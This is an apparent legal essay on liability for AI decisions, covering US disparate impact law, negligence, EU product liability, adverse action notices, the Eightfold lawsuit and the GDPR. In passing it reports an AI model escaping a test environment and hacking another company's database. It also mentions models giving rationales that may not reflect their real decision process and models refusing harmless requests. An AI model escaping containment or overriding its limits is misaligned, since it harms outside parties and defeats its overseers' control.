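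The office would first weaken the business necessity requirement. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements would be presumed job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down these same requirements in *Griggs*. The office attributes that ruling to a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, but the Court ruled for the workers despite a finding that the company had not intended to discriminate.

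Under this standard, an employer could probably defend a hiring model that predicts performance only slightly better than chance. The employer would not need a careful validation study either. The office considers the 1978 guidelines on such studies unlawful and complains that they list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance. Some of that paperwork may well be excessive, but the office would also remove much of the pressure on employers to find out whether an opaque model works.

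The office would also require plaintiffs to state facts in their first filings showing that the particular practice caused the disparity. Rejected applicants rarely have such facts until a court orders the company to provide access, so a strict requirement this early could block claims that the evidence would have supported.

Finally, a plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative works equally well, taking account of its cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. If a court applied this rule to the mortgage lender from the earlier examples, the equally accurate alternative model could still qualify, provided it cost no more to run. A model that was half a percentage point less accurate would almost certainly fail, however much it narrowed the gap.

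This last proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. The office treats an employer's refusal of an equally good, less discriminatory alternative as evidence of intent to discriminate. But it also argues that a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that learns of such an alternative may therefore risk liability whether it refuses to switch or switches in order to narrow the gap. *Ricci* partly resolves this conflict, because it lets an employer act on race when it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The office points out that the Court has never decided whether the Constitution permits this.

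### Whether sceptics should accept claims against algorithms

Kim and Eisler think that claims against algorithms should be the easiest for sceptics to accept. They read the Supreme Court's recent decisions as reflecting a worry that judges will second-guess human discretion, which a model does not have. They also argue that precise measurements reduce the danger of informal quotas, and that clean evidence helps expose hidden discrimination, a purpose that even sceptics like Scalia accepted.

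This answers a worry about vague claims and meddling judges better than it answers the constitutional objection, which concerns what companies do in response to a gap. Developers can respond very precisely, by choosing the model with the smallest racial disparity. Banks and colleagues warn that courts could treat even retraining a hiring model to narrow a racial gap as discrimination. Scholars they cite disagree about this. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expected in 2020 that courts would regard most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action, while Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that correcting a model's bias does not classify anyone by race.

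Timing may matter too. New Haven discarded its results after firefighters had spent months preparing for the exam. The Court said in *Ricci* that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A company that compares models before it scores any applicants is in a better legal position than New Haven was, although no company's position is secure while the law is changing.

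Disparities are also weaker evidence of intent when a model makes the decisions. A disparity in a manager's decisions may be evidence of that manager's prejudice, whereas one in a model's decisions may come from correlations in the training data that nobody at the company knew about. If liability depends on probable intent, an opaque model could give a company a defence that a prejudiced manager would not have. Claims against algorithms are easier to prove than claims against people only if the law continues to prohibit unjustified effects regardless of intent.

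### Which claims survive

Title VII still contains its disparate impact provisions, and *Griggs* remains binding precedent. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and workers can still sue their employers. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, because distinctions by age are not as constitutionally suspect as distinctions by race. It therefore does not cover the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

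Claims over home loans can still rely on the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development adopted a rule on disparate impact in 2013, narrowed it in 2020, restored it in 2023 and proposed deleting it in January 2026. But the Supreme Court relied on the statute when it allowed disparate-impact claims in 2015, so borrowers could bring them even without a federal rule.

Borrowers have less protection with other kinds of credit, such as car loans and credit cards. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact, and some lower courts have said that it does. Judges no longer have to defer to agencies, so they can reject the CFPB's reading. But the statute protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. So lenders may have a defence for decisions they make while the new rule is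 in force.

Two lawsuits aim to overturn that rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

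State law has also become more important. California and New York apply broader disparate impact standards than federal law does, according to the National Law Review. New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on 15 December 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026 to block the rule. According to the association's account in Romero (2026), *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, challengers can use national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicant data, and do not have to show that a gap is large or statistically significant. The association also says that in housing and home lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

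If that account is accurate, the rule would address one of the biggest obstacles to challenging an opaque model, because the lender would bear the consequences of failing to search for alternatives. The provisions on statistics are harder to defend, because census figures cannot show how a model treats actual applicants, and without a significance test a small lender could face a claim over a gap that arose by chance. The association argues that the rule violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law, so the case could test the constitutional objection in lending.

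### What a refused borrower can still prove

The CFPB ended disparate impact liability but kept the duty to give refused applicants reasons, which comes from the credit statute itself. According to Rouzer, the October lawsuit challenges that change as well as the bureau's decisions to narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying and to restrict credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups.

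The woman who was refused a mortgage can therefore still challenge the reasons given in her letter. Because she applied for a home loan, she can also challenge the gap in approval rates under the Fair Housing Act. If she had applied for a credit card, the gap alone would not break federal law as the agencies now read it. She could still try to prove that the letter gave the wrong reasons, which would violate the notice rules even if the lender had not discriminated.

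She could also try to prove intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparity can sometimes suggest intent, and that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral factor because it believes the factor tracks race. A false reason in the letter could support her case by suggesting that the lender had something to hide. But if a model came to rely on her neighbourhood during training, nobody at the lender may have chosen that factor.

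A counterfactual test might help her, because the office explains causation by asking whether changing an input would change the outcome. An expert can change only her race or religion and run the model again. Yet the office also says that the characteristic must be "a conscious factor in the creditor's decision". A lender may not know that its language model reacts to an applicant's religion, as the model did in the loan example from Arcuschin and colleagues. A court would have to decide whether the lender is responsible for that reaction as if it were the lender's own intent. If not, the inaccurate letter might be the only violation she could prove.

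## Negligence, the reasonable person and defective products

In a negligence case, the refused borrower would have to prove that the lender was careless and that its carelessness injured her, but not that it acted with intent. American courts rarely allow such claims for purely financial losses, so negligence law is most useful when a model physically injures someone. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule its operations. The agent wrongly gives a cardiac patient low priority, and the patient dies.

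### What the patient's family would have to prove

The family would have to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care. The hospital plainly did. The agent's developer never dealt with the patient, but that has not been a barrier since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), when New York's highest court let a driver sue the maker of a car with a defective wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. The family would also have to prove breach, meaning that the hospital or the developer took less care than a reasonable person would have.

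Causation has two parts. It must be likely that the patient would have lived if the defendant had been careful, and the death must be closely enough connected to the risk the defendant created for liability to be fair, which lawyers call proximate cause. Finally, there must be an injury, which nobody would dispute here. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide the rest.

The reasonable person is an objective standard, so a jury can apply it without knowing what the defendant was thinking. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English landowner built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. When people warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. After it burned the cottages down, his lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement. But the judges held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent man, so it did not matter whether his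 account of his own thinking was true.

A jury would judge the hospital in the same way, by asking whether a careful hospital would have tested the agent more thoroughly or had a doctor check changes to the surgical list. The agent may have written that the patient was stable and could wait, but the family's case does not depend on whether that explanation accurately described how the agent made its decision. The explanation would matter mainly if staff had relied on it, and the jury would then have to decide whether a careful hospital would trust such explanations.

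### The Hand formula

To decide whether a precaution was worth taking, courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be and how much the precaution would have cost. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

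Suppose a developer skipped a $50,000 test that would have averted a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The test would have reduced the expected loss by 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000, which is twice its cost, so the developer should have run it. Managers may explain that they had a deadline to meet or that the engineers thought the test was redundant, but neither reason changes this calculation. An explanation helps the developer only if it provides evidence about the cost of the test, the probability of the loss or its size. If the engineers had good grounds to put the risk below 0.5%, for example, the test would have cost more than the expected loss it prevented.

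Hand's own case involved a false explanation. A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the employee in charge of it was ashore. He had been away for 21 hours and made up a story to explain his absence. Hand treated the story as evidence that the man had no excuse, and held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Juries seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The probability is hard to estimate for a new kind of model, and jurors have to judge it by what the developer knew or should have known at the time. A developer can't settle the matter by showing that its competitors skipped the same test, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless.

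### Agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. An American politician who sues for defamation, for example, has to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that current AI programs do not have intentions as people do. So if liability depends on intent, a company might escape it by using a program.

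The two Yale law professors would instead hold the people and companies that design, train and deploy programs to objective standards that depend on the activity. The standard might be reasonable care, strict liability or, for a program that gives clients financial advice, the especially high standard that applies to a human adviser with the same duties. They argue that nobody should be able to get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

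Ayres and Balkin accept that courts have good reasons to ask about intent when a person is on trial. People who fear punishment for an honest mistake may keep quiet, so the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors in cases about threats to show that the speaker had some awareness of how others would take the words. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence, but a developer that fears lawsuits may make its model refuse harmless requests, which hurts its users. A standard of reasonable care limits this problem because it does not require the company to prevent every harmful output.

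Where a rule does require intent, Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. This is still a proposal, and it conflicts with the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower reading of credit discrimination.

### A bad output from a careful company

A court could ask whether the company acted reasonably when it built or deployed the model, or whether a reasonable person would have produced the same output, and the answers can differ. Suppose radiologists miss ten of every thousand tumours and a model misses only four, but one of those four is so obvious that any competent radiologist would have seen it. A reasonable radiologist would not have written that report, but the hospital may still have acted reasonably by adopting the model, since it misses fewer than half as many tumours. Conversely, a hospital that installed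 an untested model would be careless even if the model's first hundred reports were all correct, although it would owe no damages until someone was hurt.

Ayres and Balkin think courts should examine the company's conduct. In their example, a user asks a language model to list someone's crimes and receives a list of crimes that never happened. A journalist who published such a list without checking it would be negligent. But a language model predicts text rather than researching a story as a journalist does before publication, so Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a product with a defective design. A court would ask whether the developer chose its training data carefully, filtered and tested the outputs, fixed problems as they appeared and warned users. A warning alone would not excuse a careless design.

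Mark Walters, a radio host, brought a claim of this kind against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent.

Opacity is also less of an obstacle when the court examines the company's conduct, because lawyers can read emails and test results and question the people who approved a release. If the court instead asked whether the model had reasoned as a sensible person would, the parties would probably argue over the model's stated rationale, which might not reflect how it produced its output.

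### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Legal scholars have mostly favored alternatives to negligence for AI. Matthew Scherer proposed strict liability for systems that a specialist agency had not certified as safe. Jin Yoshikawa suggested replacing most lawsuits over AI injuries with public insurance. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about automated vehicles, predicted that arguments about fault would become expensive inquiries into obscure engineering failures.

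Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. He thinks Abraham and Rabin exaggerate the difficulty of applying it. In ordinary cases about car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the fatality rate for that model of car, and they could do the same for a car that drives itself. They don't need to understand how the AI model works internally, just as they don't need to understand the neuroscience of a driver who made a mistake.

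Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, objects that current science cannot predict or prevent some harmful behaviour, so in those cases a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer had failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be the careless act. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This seems right as a matter of law, but a jury would find it much harder to compare the total benefits of a general-purpose model with its total risks than to decide whether one $50,000 test was worthwhile.

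Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because of those benefits. Suppose a user asks for code that is probably for a harmless purpose but could be used in an attack. Under strict liability, the developer would have a strong incentive to refuse, because it would pay for any attack while most of the value of the harmless uses would go to other people. Under a negligence rule, the developer could defend itself by showing that the benefits justified the risk.

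Negligence also covers more situations than product liability, which normally applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. OpenAI had not supplied the model to the victim or to an attacker, so product liability would be a poor fit.

#### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

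Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes for a model that could cause $200 billion in damage. The table adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected losses, assuming the developer can lose only its $5 billion. The last column also assumes that a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

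| Safety programme | Programme cost | Risk of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

The basic programme is cheapest for the developer under strict liability, because a disaster would ruin the developer no matter how careful it had been. A negligence rule makes the advanced programme cheapest, because adopting that programme removes the developer's liability.

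But the Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and reduces the expected damage by $800 million. If courts required that programme, the developer would save money by returning to the basic one and risking bankruptcy. Negligence therefore gives the developer a better incentive only if courts require less care than the formula does. Neither rule solves the underlying problem that a company can't lose more than it owns.

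#### Malfunction as evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan concedes that proving breach can be expensive. He thinks that if a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family should not have to pay experts to find the developer's exact mistake. The negligence doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") already lets a jury infer carelessness from some accidents, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window.

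He would extend it to models that clearly malfunction. A court might recognise a malfunction if the same behaviour by a person would be a crime, if it violated clear public expectations of safety, or if it contradicted the developer's own specific intentions for the model. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence of breach. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either version would let the family use the model's output as evidence about the company's conduct without having to explain why the model produced it.

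### The defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm

A developer might admit that its model injured someone but argue that the sequence of events was unforeseeable. Yavar Bathaee asked in 2018 how a reasonable person could foresee what a model would do if its own creators could not. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that AI systems can act in ways their developers did not program or fully foresee, which makes existing law harder to apply.

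Abungu, a researcher affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI, replies that foreseeability should concern the general kind of harm. Courts already take this approach when they decide whether someone was careless. Abungu borrows the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers. In the hospital case, it would be enough that a scheduling agent might foreseeably delay urgent surgery, even if nobody predicted which combination of inputs would mislead it. Weil and Herbosch also think a foreseeable category of harm should be enough.

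The reply does not always defeat the defence. A claim can still fail on proximate cause if the harm resulted from a sufficiently unexpected chain of events. In most states judges also consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, and many of them look closely at the particular injury. The family could then lose before a jury heard the evidence. Abungu wants judges to treat injuries caused by the misalignment, malfunction or misuse of autonomous agents as a foreseeable category of harm. Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote, so developers would not be liable for every such injury.

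Abungu justifies this change by arguing that developers chose opaque models for their accuracy when they could have used more transparent methods, such as simple decision trees. This is persuasive for a credit model if a simpler one would predict almost as well, but less so for a language model, because no decision tree can hold a conversation. Even then, a jury can ask whether it was reasonable to choose an opaque model for a task such as scheduling surgery.

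So far, scholars have discussed this defence more than defendants have used it. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer facing a claim over its model's dangerous behaviour argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. California has since barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that courts can still divide liability among several parties when they reject this defence. A jury might blame the developer for poor testing and the hospital for letting the agent reorder the list without a doctor's approval.

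### Defective products

In a product liability case, the claimant tries to prove that the product was defective. In the United States this can be close to proving negligence, because courts often judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness. American courts have not resolved whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida decided in 2025 that a chatbot was one, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

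*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes that doubt in the European Union by defining software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer is then liable however careful it was. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and earlier products remain under the older rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline could have trouble using the new rules.

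#### How Articles 9 and 10 work

Suppose an insulin pump sold in 2027 uses an opaque model to set doses, and a patient collapses with low blood sugar. Under Article 10 she has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, even though the manufacturer has most of the evidence.

Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim credible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. She could submit her glucose readings and a doctor's report, and ask for the dosing logs, test results and records of similar incidents. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort would be proportionate. The manufacturer may have to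 create new documents by compiling the evidence it has.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the pump broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction injured her. A pump that lacked legally required logging could count as breaking those safety rules. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

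Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the claimant may be no wiser, because nobody can interpret the model. Article 10 covers this situation too, and can lower the standard of proof she has to meet. If proving the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult, but she shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. According to the directive's recitals, which set out its reasoning, she does not have to describe the AI system's characteristics or explain how they make causation harder to prove.

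The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might run the patient's readings through the same version of the model and show that the dose was safe. The model's own explanation of the dose would be much weaker evidence.

The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is no excuse. Member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The recitals say that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. It is not clear how courts will reconcile that principle with the defence when a model does something truly new.

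#### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless people use it solely for work, and damage to data, unless people use it even partly for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own, so a European who was refused a mortgage would have to rely on other laws.

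In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants who allege negligence must therefore rely on national rules on evidence and proof.

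### Injuries without a winnable case

People have to notice an injury before they can sue over it. The European policy think tank interface observes that harms can be hard to identify and prove when they are immaterial or appear only over time or at scale. If a faulty pricing model costs 100,000 people $40 each, the total loss is $4 million. Most would never know, and hardly any would hire a lawyer to recover $40.

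Other people know they have been hurt but have no legal claim. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a carelessly built AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human seller would be liable for fraud, but the model is not a legal person, and its developer usually owes no duty of care to prevent purely financial loss. He suggests that courts should require developers to take care not to release agents that do what the law forbids people to do.

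#### Causation in a single case

Even a serious physical injury may be impossible to trace to the developer's carelessness. Suppose a model injures ten of its 10,000 users, and a test that the developer should have run would have reduced this to six. Skipping the test caused four of the ten injuries, but nobody can tell which four. The chance that it caused any particular victim's injury is 40%, which is below the usual civil standard of more likely than not. All ten could therefore lose, although the developer was careless and hurt four people. If the test would have prevented six of the injuries, the chance would be 60% and all ten could win.

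American courts sometimes relax the standard. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that failed to keep logs might deserve a similar burden of proof.

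Unlike a drowning, a software failure can be rerun with the missing safeguard in place. If the developer kept the old version and later added the safeguard, an expert could run the victim's inputs through both versions many times. If the old version usually gave the dangerous answer and the new one almost never did, the victim would have good evidence that the safeguard would have helped.

#### The developer's own records

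To show that it was careful, a developer usually relies on evidence it created itself. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI answered that the model, GPT-4o, had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and cited its own published scorecard.

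A company's account of its own care, like a model's rationale, can be convincing but wrong. Courts have better ways to check the company's account, because they can demand documents from the time and question employees under oath, but they can't obtain test results if nobody ran the tests.

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage such tests. Good records may help a developer show that it took care, but they may also show that it knew about a danger, which could expose it to punitive damages as well as compensation. Developers can also avoid creating other evidence. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it, but if it lets anyone download the model, the victim of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or credible independent experts to check that developers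 are properly investigating and reducing risks before anyone is hurt.

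## Laws that require reasons for individual decisions

Several laws entitle people who are refused a loan, a job or a benefit to a reason, or at least to some information about how a model processed their case. A refused borrower does not have to prove an injury to get a reason. The laws differ in how much the decision-maker must disclose and in who would notice if the disclosure were false.

### Adverse action notices

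American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In certain circumstances, they must also explain closing an account or cutting a customer's credit limit. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement of reasons is called an adverse action notice.

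Under Regulation B, a lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It cannot just write that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. But the notice can be very short. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the applicant can't tell whether she moved too recently. If the age of her car lowered her score, the lender has to say so, even if that reason seems odd to her.

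The reasons must also be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this requirement to both the wording and the purposes of the law, but shows that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The commentary accepts several methods of selecting reasons, and two lawful methods can select different reasons for the same applicant. The rule therefore clearly forbids invented reasons, but is less clear about which of several real reasons should appear in the letter.

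Courts enforced the rule long before lenders used machine learning. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a car finance company told an applicant that his credit references were insufficient, a stock phrase from the government's sample form. The actual reason was that his credit history was too short. A federal appeals court held that the phrase was too vague and that using the sample form did not excuse the company.

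#### The two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB explained in two circulars how these rules apply to models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders may not use an algorithm if its complexity prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) adds that lenders may not pick a reason from the sample form unless it specifically and accurately describes why they refused the applicant. For example, if a model marked someone down because of their profession, a notice citing low projected income would probably not be enough.

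The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It very likely withdrew the 2023 circular too. The bureau has marked that circular's page as archived, and *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a newsletter from the law firm WBK, reports that it withdrew "multiple" items on adverse action notices for AI credit models. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

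This changed less than one might expect, because the circulars interpreted a duty that comes from the statute and Regulation B. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023) argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* that the later circular contradicted existing law and created uncertainty. Critics have a point about the amount of detail, since the commentary lets lenders name a factor in a few words, but much less of one about accuracy, because the court in *Fischl* had rejected a misleading stock reason forty years earlier.

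#### Who would catch a false notice

Nobody checks a notice before the lender sends it. Lenders must generally keep their records of consumer applications for 25 months, and regulators can examine them. An applicant can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000. In a class action, punitive damages cannot exceed the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of the lender's net worth, which is a small sum for a national bank.

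Regulation B also excuses inadvertent errors, such as a clerical or electronic fault that occurs despite reasonable procedures to prevent it. A lender whose explanation software identified the wrong factor might try this defence. It seems plausible if a bug caused the error, but not if the lender knew the method was unreliable or had never tested it.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires another notice when a lender refuses credit based even partly on a report from an outside company such as a credit bureau. The lender must name that company and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. It must also disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered the score. These factors explain the score, and under the commentary to Regulation B the lender cannot give them in place of its reasons for the refusal. Most courts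 have held that only regulators can enforce this notice requirement.

The FCRA is much more useful for correcting wrong data than for catching wrong reasons. The woman who was refused a mortgage could have a debt removed from her file if she had already repaid it. But if the file was correct and the lender gave a false account of how it used the file, the credit bureau would have nothing to correct.

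### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

No federal law gives rejected job applicants a general right to reasons, so two applicants are trying to use the FCRA instead. Erin Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience, mostly in product management, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025. PayPal, which used hiring software from Eightfold AI, did not interview her for either. She and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court in January 2026. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, thinks theirs could be the first suit to argue that an AI hiring tool violates the FCRA.

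Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) describes how Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5. A language model compares the applicant's experience with the job. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, and how closely the applicant resembles the hiring manager and successful employees. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past applications, combines these features into a score. An Eightfold engineer called this last step "fast explainable inference", but the plaintiffs say that applicants cannot see the result and employers often discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications.

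The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, and that its scores are consumer reports. If so, an employer would have to tell applicants in a separate document that it intended to obtain a report, and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, it would have to give them a copy and a chance to dispute it. Eightfold would have to get employers to certify that they did all this, follow reasonable procedures to make its reports accurate, and investigate disputes. Damages for each wilful violation are $100 to $1,000, so one violation for each of 100,000 applicants could cost $10 million to $100 million. The plaintiffs do not need to show that the software discriminates.

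Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). Polenberg, a business trial lawyer, takes a similar view in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He compares Eightfold to a company that sells database software, which does not become a reporting agency when its customers store personal data. He adds that an AI model produces an assessment only when someone activates it.

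The database comparison is weak because a Match Score is a new judgement about the applicant, while a database returns what the customer put in. The Act covers companies that evaluate information as well as those that assemble it. Credit bureaus also produce reports at a lender's request. But Polenberg is right that courts should ask who gathered the information. The plaintiffs cite Eightfold's own privacy policy, which says that it takes professional data from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Eightfold responds that its platform uses data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green, 2026). In 2024 the CFPB said that the Act could cover a company that used public sources or other employers' data to score workers, but it rescinded that guidance in 2025.

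Eightfold moved the case to federal court. On 4 August 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the company's motion to dismiss. She had not ruled by early September, when Epstein Becker Green last reported on the case.

Even if Kistler won her case completely, she would not be entitled to a reason for her rejection. People can ask a reporting agency for their files, but the Act does not require the agency to include credit scores or "any other risk scores or predictors". If a court decides that the score is itself the report, the copy that an employer provides before rejecting someone might still contain it. Kistler could then learn that she had scored 2.5, and correct a missing qualification. She would still not know which feature had kept her from getting the interview, and it is hard to see how anyone could dispute a prediction about her future job titles.

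Several states now require notices about AI in hiring, but these can be even less informative about an individual decision. From October 2027, Connecticut's new law will require employers to name the tool, list the kinds of personal data it analyses and say how it will assess that data, according to Epstein Becker Green. An employer could probably comply by sending every applicant the same text.

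### When a score counts as a decision

In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if the law authorises them. The person must generally be able to contest the decision and have a human review it. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

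Scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to have a particular decision explained. Only recital 71, in the regulation's non-binding preamble, expressly mentions such an explanation. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, thought the whole debate was misguided. An isolated person who receives a technical explanation still has little information and even less power, so they wanted institutions to justify their aims and design choices to regulators. Their point about power is good, but the Court of Justice has since interpreted the individual right generously in two cases about credit scores.

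The first case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave it information about her, and she asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

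The Court rejected this argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the person could not get the information from the agency, which would have made no decision, or from the lender, which generally does not have it.

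Eightfold's defence in California resembles the one that failed for SCHUFA, although the statutes are very different. Under the European test, SCHUFA's duties depend on how much its customers rely on its scores, which SCHUFA may not know and an applicant usually cannot find out. If one bank refuses almost everybody with a low score and another gives the score little weight, the same score could count as a decision at the first bank but not at the second.

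### What a company has to explain

The second case was the Austrian dispute over a refused phone contract. Before it reached the Court, the customer won a ruling that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had not given enough information. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling refused to act because it thought the company had done enough, even though the company had supplied nothing more.

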